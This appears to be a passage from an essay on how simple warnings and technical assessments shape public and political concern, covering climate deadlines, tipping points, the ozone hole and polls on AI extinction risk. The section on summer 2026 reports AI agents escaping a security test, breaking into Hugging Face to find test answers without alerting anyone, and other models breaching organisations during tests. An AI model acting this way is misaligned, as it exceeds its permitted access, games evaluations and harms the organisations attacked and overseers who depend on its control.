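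Swiss voters have since voted on both kinds of target. In June 2023, 59% approved a law requiring net zero emissions by 2050. In February 2025, about 70% rejected a proposal that would have given the country ten years to bring its economy within its share of several planetary boundaries. The proposals differed in more than the number of variables. The net zero law had the government's support, included subsidies and allowed 27 years, while the government opposed the boundaries proposal and warned of its costs. A proposal to reach net zero in ten years might have failed just as badly, so the results don't establish that voters prefer a single number.

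### Where "12 years" came from

The IPCC reported in October 2018 that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the current rate. *The Guardian* reported that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, and other news organisations ran similar headlines. Journalists had taken the earliest year in the IPCC's range for reaching 1.5°C and presented it as the deadline for action.

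The phrase spread quickly. Greta Thunberg used it in speeches, and in January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the world ending in 12 years without action. Asayama and colleagues write that the headlines "sparked" calls for urgent action, including the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency in May 2019.

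Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, and Extinction Rebellion's founders were already organising before the IPCC report appeared that October, so the deadline could not have created either movement. It may have helped them recruit, because it gave protesters a date to put on placards, backed by the authority of the UN.

### The case against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues understand why campaigners prefer time to tonnes or degrees. Most people have no feel for a gigatonne, but everyone has missed a deadline. Their objection is that a deadline gives politicians a reason to extend it, and that there are several ways to do this without cutting emissions faster:

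- They can let the temperature pass 1.5°C and promise to bring it down later.
- They can count on future machines or forests to remove carbon dioxide.
- They can reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which cools the planet while carbon dioxide continues to build up.

Asayama and colleagues also fear that a government could use the word "emergency" to justify authoritarian measures, that people outside the environmental movement will find the message alarmist, and that policies will "hit the numbers" while neglecting justice. If the deadline passes without an obvious disaster, scientists may seem to have raised a false alarm. They want the IPCC to challenge the 12-year claim publicly.

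Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, objected that protest movements and climate negotiations already focus on a temperature target, and asked why anyone would work against it. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since people can defend a temperature limit without claiming that action after 2030 will be too late.

Researchers have tested a few of the critics' predictions about how people will react. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 online participants. Compared with a control group, people who read a news article with the 12-year message saw climate change as a greater threat, were more in favour of governments making it a priority, and believed more strongly that individual and joint action would help. That contradicts the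 fear that deadlines make people feel helpless, at least straight after reading. An article that rejected the deadline also strengthened belief in individual and joint action, so a deadline was not necessary for that effect.

The wording of a deadline also affects how people respond. King's College London's *Is that the time?* compares "water shortages by 2046" with "water shortages within 20 years". In four online studies and a field experiment, researchers found that stating the time left made environmental threats feel closer and increased engagement and donations. Yet London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports that 93% of the headlines in the researchers' sample gave a date, possibly because editors dislike giving a number of years that will soon need updating.

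These experiments varied the presence of a deadline or its wording. None compared a deadline with an account of several causes, and a headline about water shortages is very different from a clock on a public building. A large clock of this kind appeared in New York's Union Square in September 2020, showing 7 years and 102 days left. Its creators later added the share of the world's energy that comes from renewable sources. In terms of Witte's model, they put a sign of progress next to the threat but still gave no guidance on what to do.

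The cry-wolf prediction is harder to test, but some deadlines have already passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They warned that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that the three years were up and raised the question of what came next. The pandemic cut emissions in 2020, but they soon recovered. Governments still resolved again in Glasgow in 2021 to pursue 1.5°C, even though the deadline had passed. It is unknown whether the public trusted the next deadline less.

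### The dispute over tipping points

Some scientists believe the climate has real thresholds. The IPCC defines a *tipping point* as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Common examples include the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north.

Kopp and colleagues argue that the term "tipping point" lumps together changes that behave differently. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but takes centuries or longer. The decline of Arctic summer sea ice, the first example in the scientific literature, seems to be reversible and roughly proportional to warming. A recent review put the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic currents anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming, and in at least some climate models the currents collapse in one run and persist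 in another with identical emissions. If the models are right, there may be no single temperature at which the currents collapse.

Kopp and his colleagues also argue that governments usually change policy after a visible crisis, such as a flood or a heat wave, for which experts already have remedies, and that a tipping point is too abstract to prompt such a change. Kopp told the environmental magazine Grist that nobody will ever announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing." He and his colleagues would prefer the term "potential surprises". They are also troubled by the phrase "the 1.5°C tipping point", which merges a negotiated limit with a physical one. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that even participants in climate negotiations confused the two.

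Tim Lenton, whose research helped establish the term "tipping point", told Grist that the paper could give readers the false impression that tipping points don't exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risk. Both views could be right, since a threshold can be physically real and still be a poor way to motivate people.

In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) tested how reading about tipping points affects concern. They surveyed 851 adults in Norway, only 13% of whom could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point. They then randomly assigned people to read about either tipping points or climate change in general. The texts were similar in length, and people answered the same questions before and after reading.

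| Average answer about concern (1 = most concerned, 5 = least) | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping-point text | 2.46 | 2.37 |
| General climate text | 2.54 | 2.54 |

Nadeau and colleagues report a very small effect of 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.27. This may be an overestimate, because the groups differed by 0.17 points afterwards but had already differed by 0.08 points before reading. The text could therefore have caused a change of about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations.

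They contrast this with an earlier German experiment, whose 381 participants were mostly well educated and already worried. Some saw a graph of temperature rising steadily, and others saw one that curved sharply upwards, with a text about tipping points. The second group rated abrupt changes as more likely (5.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), but was no more worried and felt no less able to help. Both groups offered about €7 more of a possible €50 prize to environmental organisations than people who had seen no message, with no difference between the two graphs.

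So far, reading about tipping points seems neither to frighten people into action nor to paralyse them. Both experiments varied the description of how the climate changes, not the number of causes named. In a much larger study, the economist Stantcheva and her colleagues surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them educational videos. Videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for those policies, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. This suggests using any extra words to explain the policies, which a fuller account of the danger may or may not do.

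### After the first year above 1.5°C

In 2024 the global average temperature for a calendar year was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time, at about 1.55°C according to the World Meteorological Organization. This did not formally breach the Paris limit, which refers to long-term warming. Scientists usually measure that over 20 years, so an average centred on the year of crossing would confirm it only a decade later. Until then, a minister can dispute a campaigner's claim that the limit has been passed.

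Institutions have continued to use the 1.5°C limit. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice treated it as the primary temperature goal that governments had agreed under the Paris Agreement, which gives lawyers a standard to cite against those governments. That October the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said an overshoot was inevitable but urged governments to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

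The limit has thus become a level to return to, one of the extensions that Asayama and colleagues described in 2019. Asayama and Hulme (2019), in *Engineering climate debt*, compared this strategy to risky mortgage lending, because each year of delay adds to a debt that somebody must later repay. If removing carbon dioxide cools the planet as much as emitting it warms it, undoing 0.2°C of warming would require removing about 440 billion tonnes, or 11 years of emissions at the present rate. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* reports a related objection from the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj and his colleagues, that a plan aimed only at the temperature in 2100 permits dangerous warming before then and leaves the burden to younger people.

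Kopp told Grist that if people think scientists called 1.5°C a tipping point and then see that "nothing happened", they may stop listening while the real dangers grow. His paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, and the evidence on false alarms from storms is mixed. He and his colleagues would have scientists stress that every fraction of a degree matters. That message is accurate and will remain so however much the planet warms, but it lacks what made the limit useful in negotiations, which was a defined point at which to stop.

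### The hole that everyone could picture

In May 1985, three British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy this ozone. Journalists and scientists soon called the thin region a hole, though it still contains some ozone. Scientists mark its edge by convention at 220 Dobson units, which measure the total ozone overhead.

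Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later tightened this to a ban. The ozone layer is now recovering, and ozone depletion is one of the two planetary boundaries that the world has not crossed.

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar, in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, explained why the public grasped the danger of the ozone hole but not that of climate change. People knew from science fiction what it meant for a shield to fail and let deadly rays through, so they could understand the threat without knowing any chemistry. The risk also felt immediate, because anyone who sunbathed could imagine getting skin cancer. Global warming had no comparable image, and its effects were hard to tell from ordinary weather. Ungar's account is plausible, but it compares two cases that differ in many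 other ways.

People can also connect an image that spreads this well to the wrong problem. Meira Cartea (2016) reports in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* that eight in ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change. They remember the symbol and a human cause, but they might think the remedy is to stop using spray cans.

It is less clear that the hole produced the Montreal Protocol. Americans had turned away from aerosol sprays in the mid-1970s, after chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, seven years before the British paper reported the hole. Governments had also signed a framework convention on ozone two months before that paper appeared. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the hole had little influence on the talks because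 scientists had not yet proved what caused it. Public alarm may still have made it easier for politicians at home to accept the treaty.

Other explanations concern the industry. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. ClimateSight's *Ozone Depletion and Climate Change* points out that manufacturers could replace CFCs with other gases, whereas carbon dioxide comes from burning the coal, oil and gas that supply most of the world's energy. But Edward Parson, who studied the negotiations, found that many of the substitutes for CFCs arrived after governments had committed to cuts, so the treaty helped bring about the alternatives it relied on.

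The costs were also unusually low relative to the benefits. Cass Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties cites an American government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. A country that expects such a return has reason to act even if others don't. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, the kind of incentive that Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for climate.

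Negotiators themselves did not work with the image of a hole. The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three related gases called halons, and for each of the two groups it limited a weighted sum:

controlled amount = Σ (tonnes of gas i × its ozone-depleting potential)

A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1, a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. A country could therefore cut whichever CFC was cheapest to replace, as long as the total fell. The public had a picture of the danger, and officials could use this composite index of its causes to set production limits for each country.

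## Public concern about extinction by AI since 2022

Unlike the ozone hole, extinction by AI has several competing symbols and no agreed measure of the danger. Most of the symbols appeared after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people first talked to an AI system.

### A sentence, a clock, a title and a chart

The best-known warning is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show everyone how many others shared them. Seeing this would give experts the shared knowledge that Schelling's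 focal points need. The sentence doesn't specify a cause, probability or remedy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign.

The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, adapts the Doomsday Clock to the danger from AI alone. Midnight is the point at which AI systems outside human control could do serious harm. IMD first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD (2025) moved it to 20 minutes, in its largest single step, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March, where it remained in September.

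IMD's researchers set its clock by judging how well AI reasons, how far it acts without supervision, and how much it can do in the physical world. They combine expert opinion with a proprietary dashboard that covers more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, so outsiders can't recompute the setting. IMD seeks mainstream coverage to influence policy, and says it aims to raise awareness rather than alarm. The setting can't be compared with the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds, because the two midnights represent different events and neither scale measures time. Someone who compared them might wrongly conclude that AI leaves humanity nearly 13 times as long as all the dangers together.

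The six-word title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a cause and an outcome, and implies that the remedy is not to build superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to notice such a stark message and then dismiss it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a chart showing the length of task that each new model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The chart was not designed as a warning. Researchers use it for forecasting, and it doesn't cover harm, so readers have to supply the argument connecting longer tasks to extinction. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks had become too easy for the newest models.

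The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent to a multi-variable account. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. About a hundred experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review the evidence on misuse, malfunctions (including loss of human control) and wider effects such as lost jobs. Their report, written for policymakers, does not give an overall probability of catastrophe or recommend a policy.

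| Message | Intended use | Evidence of public reach |
|---|---|---|
| 22-word statement | Open up discussion, show experts' agreement | Peak in searches for "AI extinction" |
| AI Safety Clock | Inform the public, officials and business | No independent measure known |
| Book title | Win support for a ban | Bestseller lists |
| METR's chart | Track and forecast capabilities | No measure known |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Inform governments | No measure known |

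Sales and searches measure attention rather than belief. They also can't be used to compare the statement with the *International AI Safety Report*, because the report was never aimed at a mass audience.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The longest series on belief comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Since December 2022 the group has asked American adults to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so it tests whether people connect AI with extinction without being prompted.

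Each survey had about 300 participants, whom the Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who named AI and n is the number of participants.

| Survey | Share who named AI | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 |
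| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5 |

The rise over the whole period is far too large to be sampling error. The latest rise, of 10 points, is probably too large as well, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. The Observatory also thinks that awareness is growing faster than before, though it calls this speculative. The share rose by 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys and by 0.45 a month between the two before them, but with samples this small, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

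It also warns that some participants don't take the question seriously or give contradictory answers, and it does not treat 34% as a very meaningful number in itself. The trend is more informative because the method stayed the same. Even so, people who answer online surveys may have followed AI more closely than other Americans, and that gap may have widened as AI spread.

Each person can list only three events, so the share naming AI can also rise because fewer people name something else. The Covid-19 pandemic was recent in December 2022, and some people who listed a pandemic then may have had room for another answer by 2026. Naming AI also doesn't mean that a person expects extinction, because even someone who thinks all three events are almost impossible has to write something.

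### What prompted polls add

Pollsters find much more concern when they mention the danger themselves. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans online for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

An editor can turn those answers into a headline figure of 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which ones they count. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the largest figure and described it as fear, although a person can judge a risk moderate without being afraid. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of a moderate risk, but only 26% chose that answer, and the rest of the majority rated the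 risk higher.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which danger worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which is the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

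| What Americans answered in August and September 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Blaze Media |
| Name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Blaze Media |

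The answers a poll offers also affect how much support a policy seems to have. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of those who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown if the pollsters had offered one.

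The most popular measure was a more modest requirement that companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour and 9% opposed. Republicans and Democrats differed less than they do on many issues. In Politico's poll, 61% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats saw at least a moderate risk, and 44% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats favoured a pause.

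### Worried about AI, voting on prices

Extinction by AI is still not a leading political issue. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, and respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless report that around 60% of people in various polls expressed concern about losing control of AI.

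In the United States, newer polls show what AI has to compete with:

- Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, reported the leading national problems in May.
- Butler, in *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living*, describes a July survey in which the cost of living ranked first and the economy second.
- Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, listed the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities in late October.

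High concern and low salience can coexist because polls measure them with different questions. Suppose everyone in a country rates their worry about prices at 9 out of 10 and their worry about AI at 7. When asked about AI alone, everyone would say they are worried, but nobody would name it as the single most important issue.

People's opinion of an issue and the priority they give it can also change separately. In the surveys Butler describes, the share of Americans who called the Iran war their top concern fell from 24% in April to 10% in July, but people did not come to see the war more favourably. Prices are hard to displace as a top concern because people see them whenever they shop, whereas no one has experienced extinction.

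Public concern about an issue can rise quickly after an event and then fade. A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as their top concern. By August 2026 the share was below 1%, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). If concern about AI follows the same pattern, it could rise for months after a frightening incident and then disappear from the public's top concerns after a few quiet years.

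Polls may also record some worry about AI under other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. A worker who expects software to replace her may tell a pollster that her main issue is the economy. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

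AI ranks much higher in a survey of fears than in surveys of issues. In April 2026, Chapman University asked 1,221 Americans how afraid they were of a long list of things. According to the Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, corrupt officials came first, at 61.1%, AI harming politics came third, at 51.9%, and AI harming the economy came seventh, at 49.7%.

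The researchers had never asked about these fears before, so AI's first appearance in the top ten does not show a sudden rise. People also rated each fear separately instead of ranking them. The two highly ranked fears concern elections and incomes, which again suggests that worry about AI is mostly worry about familiar things.

### What people searched for

Search data are a rough measure of attention that does not depend on a pollster's wording. Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Interest in "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on searches.

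Searches for "AI suicide" had larger peaks, which followed news of three people who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots: a Belgian man, reported in spring 2023; Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, in October 2024; and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the last of these stories, then rose. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little then, which Trippenbach and colleagues treat as a by-product of the wider interest.

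This supports their argument that harm to a person readers can picture draws more attention than a warning about harm to everyone. It is weaker evidence that such stories create demand for regulation. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and American state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety, so the news was partly about regulation. Someone who searched for "AI regulation" that week might have wanted stronger rules or might have been following the story.

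The comparison also depends on the search phrases chosen. Google scales its figures to the highest point on the chart, so a high peak for one term makes all the others look small. A person frightened by the 2023 statement might have searched for the name of a signatory, or not searched at all, since the whole message fits in a headline. A report of a death leaves much more to look up. Awareness doubled in the Observatory's surveys between April 2023 and December 2025 while searches for "AI extinction" remained low, so people can evidently learn of the danger without searching for it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

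### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a security test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's inquiry in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Tang writes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and that none tried to alert a human. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

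The Observatory's latest survey followed within weeks. Its report suggests that the "rogue AI summer", the press coverage and faster progress in AI caused the rise to 34%, but presents this as the researchers' personal impression. The table lists each change in awareness alongside the events between surveys.

| Period | Change in points a month | Warnings | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | +1.25 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | ChatGPT spreads, OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
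| April 2023 to April 2024 | +0.25 | The 22-word statement | Bletchley Park summit |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | +0.45 | AI Safety Clock, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Teenagers' deaths, more capable models |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | +1.25 | Both clocks move closer to midnight, AI company employees publish a letter | Break-ins, longer tasks |

The most famous simple message appeared in the period when awareness grew most slowly. This counts against the view that the statement raised awareness, but it doesn't show that the statement failed. Its effect may have peaked in the summer of 2023 and faded before the next survey, or awareness might have fallen without it. The margins of error are also wide, so the true change in that period could have been anywhere between a fall of 2 or 3 points and a rise of 8 or 9.

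The fast growth since December 2025 has several possible causes. Better models made predictions about AI more believable, made break-ins possible and gave journalists more to write about. Campaigners then had fresh evidence to cite. These influences all grew together, and four intervals are too few to separate them, so any estimate of their individual effects would depend almost entirely on its assumptions.

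The influences of messages and incidents on public concern may not be separable, even in principle. A reader who had never heard of extinction by AI might have taken the Hugging Face attack for an ordinary hacking story, while one who remembered the 2023 statement could see it as an early sign of something worse. In that case the effect depended on both the statement and the attack, and there is no clear way to divide it between them.

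Who delivers a message also matters. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Tang, who signed the 2023 statement, points out that such claims were already familiar in the field, and thinks this one spread because safety researchers still working at AI companies supported it. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the odds of this happening within the next decade above 10%. The warning spread too late to affect the August survey, but just before Politico's interviews. Nobody ran Politico's poll in August, so its 63% result cannot show whether Coxon changed anyone's mind.

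Opinion changed little on one question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after the summer. In September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. The break-ins may have made people think of AI as a threat to humanity without changing what they expect from it at home or at work.

A researcher could learn more by repeating the open question every week and matching any sudden rise to a date. It would be better still for a campaign to buy advertisements in randomly chosen cities and ask the question in every city, since all of them would get the same news about break-ins.

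### Signatures, marches and votes

There is much less data on what people have done about extinction risk from AI than on what they think about it. The clearest early count is of signatures on the pause letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the letter gathered over 30,000 signatures and heavy media coverage. It also drew the familiar complaint that it distracted from present harms. Even if every signatory had been an American adult, they would have made up about one in 9,000 of the country's adults.

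The institute published a second statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 100,000 people signed. Both documents took a minute to sign and, like the nuclear freeze, paired a simple warning with a simple demand. The second may have drawn more signatures because more people knew of the danger by then, because celebrities signed early, or because a ban is easier to understand than a limit defined by a model's name.

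Protests take more effort than signing a petition, and few people have attended them. A demonstration by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew dozens of people, while hundreds of thousands marched for the nuclear freeze. Campaign groups also offer online forms for writing to representatives, but the effort of sending a form letter is closer to that of signing a petition than to that of visiting a representative. No known data series tracks letters or donations prompted by fear of extinction, so it is unknown whether they rose with awareness.

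The people with the most detailed knowledge of AI have taken some of the riskier steps. Tang reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in late July 2026 asking the American government to support international control over the pace of AI's self-improvement. They risked annoying their employers, and Coxon gave up his job. This might mean that technical knowledge moves people to act, but these people can also attract press coverage, and their work gives them some influence over the outcome.

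Members of the public have less reason to think their effort would count. The Observatory finds that people who are aware of the danger, and some who aren't, often support a government-mandated pause. Otto, who reported the Observatory's December 2025 survey, still thought rules aimed specifically at extinction were unlikely to win majority support. Politico found 48% support for a pause, which suggests such a majority may now be close.

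Voters have had little opportunity to act on such views. There has been no known referendum on extinction by AI, and in congressional elections AI is one issue among many. People who oppose the industry can more easily fight a data centre, since it has a specific location, goes through a planning hearing and affects electricity bills. In the July survey that Butler describes, more than 70% of Americans thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits. Blocking a data centre might slow AI development a little, but it would be poor evidence that the campaigners feared extinction.

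## How politicians respond to simple warnings and to technical assessments

Most experiments on warnings recruit students or people who answer online surveys, but politicians and officials decide whether a warning changes policy. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested policymakers instead, interviewing 217 of them from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. The paper describes more than half of them as negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, but its table lists only 104 negotiators, slightly less than half.

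### One temperature, three pictures

Each policymaker first estimated how much the world would have warmed by 2100 if countries carried out their pledges, by giving a probability for each of four ranges: less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C and more than 4°C. The researchers then described one possible future, in which global emissions stay roughly constant after 2030, and showed predictions for it from 30 climate models. Finally, the policymakers gave the four probabilities again, assuming that future.

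All the policymakers saw a box covering the middle 90% of the models' predictions, with a line at the average. A third of them, chosen at random, saw only the box. Another third also saw a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside it, and the rest also saw a dot for every model.

Before seeing any forecast, at least half of the policymakers surveyed at the Paris climate conference put the chance of staying below 2°C at 8% or less. The conference adopted a stricter limit in the Paris Agreement, but the survey question assumed only the existing pledges, which countries have to renew.

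The forecasts moved most people, but not far. About 19% adopted the forecast almost exactly, while 18% changed none of their four answers. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, as:

d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

On average, people's second answers were closer to their first answers (a distance of about 0.21) than to the models' forecast (0.32). Shifting 15 percentage points from one range to another gives a distance of about 0.21.

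Policymakers who saw every model's prediction were more likely to move towards the forecast in every range except the one above 4°C. The paper's regression coefficients, which appear to be differences in probability, put the overall gain at 12 to 19 percentage points. Adding only the outlying models made no difference. Perhaps the full set of predictions helped because it showed how closely most models agree. But the gain may not be robust, because it was not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance from the forecast.

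The researchers repeated the experiment with MBA students who had spent months preparing for a simulated climate negotiation. (The paper reports 140 students in its main text but 113 in its methods section and tables.) The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' and moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did. Format made no significant difference among the students. However, tests of whether the two groups responded differently to the fullest format gave borderline results, so it is not certain that policymakers have a particular preference for detail.

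The policymakers may have held on to their first estimates for several reasons. They were more confident in them than the students were, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers did, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some people may also have doubted that emissions would stay constant and, against the instructions, answered for the future they expected, which would not necessarily mean they ignored the science.

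The experiment compared three formats for showing uncertainty about a single variable, temperature, so it did not test whether officials respond better to one cause or to several. It measured what people believed a few minutes later, and nobody has shown that the dots changed a pledge or a vote. It does suggest that extra detail need not put officials off.

### Scores that governments want to improve

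An international ranking singles out individual governments, whereas a global temperature forecast doesn't. In *Introduction to Special Issue of International Organization*, the political scientists Kelley and Simmons argue that published scores influence governments by framing an issue, giving authority to whoever publishes the scores and, most importantly, inviting repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *Scorecard Diplomacy* quotes the pair on "the itchy feeling they create of being socially watched".

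*Politics by number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) takes its main evidence from the US State Department's annual report, which grades other countries on their efforts to stop human trafficking. It found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and that countries on the report's "watch list" were also more likely to do so. This is evidence of a change in the law, which survey experiments can't provide.

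This evidence does not come from a randomised experiment, though. American officials decide which countries to grade and how, and a country with a growing trafficking problem might have passed a law anyway. The United States can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest grade, so a government may fear for its budget as well as its reputation. Governments also get advice with their grades because, according to Kelley, scorecards of this kind show which actions would earn a better score next time.

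Rankings give governments an incentive to improve their score without improving what it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A government that wants a better grade on trafficking, for example, may stop after passing a law against it, which is easier than enforcing one. Governments competed so keenly over their rank in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index that the index itself came under pressure. The Bank abandoned it in 2021 after inquiries found that staff had altered the data for several countries, including China. Most rankings are composite indices, so whoever chooses the weights also decides which shortcuts will raise a country's rank.

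The Doomsday Clock exerts little pressure of this kind because it grades the whole world. No president is embarrassed when it moves, and none can move it back alone. A score that worked like the trafficking grades would have to compare governments or companies on things they control. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index already grades AI companies. The theory predicts that companies will want better grades than their rivals, but also that some will publish a safety policy to raise their grade and then not follow it.

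### Briefing legislators on extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing British legislators in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 first briefings that she gave for the group up to February 2026. Politicians attended all but 14 of them, and the rest were with staff only. The politicians came from every part of the United Kingdom and several parties.

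ControlAI asked each politician to support a statement of three short paragraphs. The first repeats the message of the 22-word statement of 2023. The second contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, described as a threat to national and global security. The third is a request for the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. The statement pairs a simple warning with a demand, without giving a probability or a causal model.

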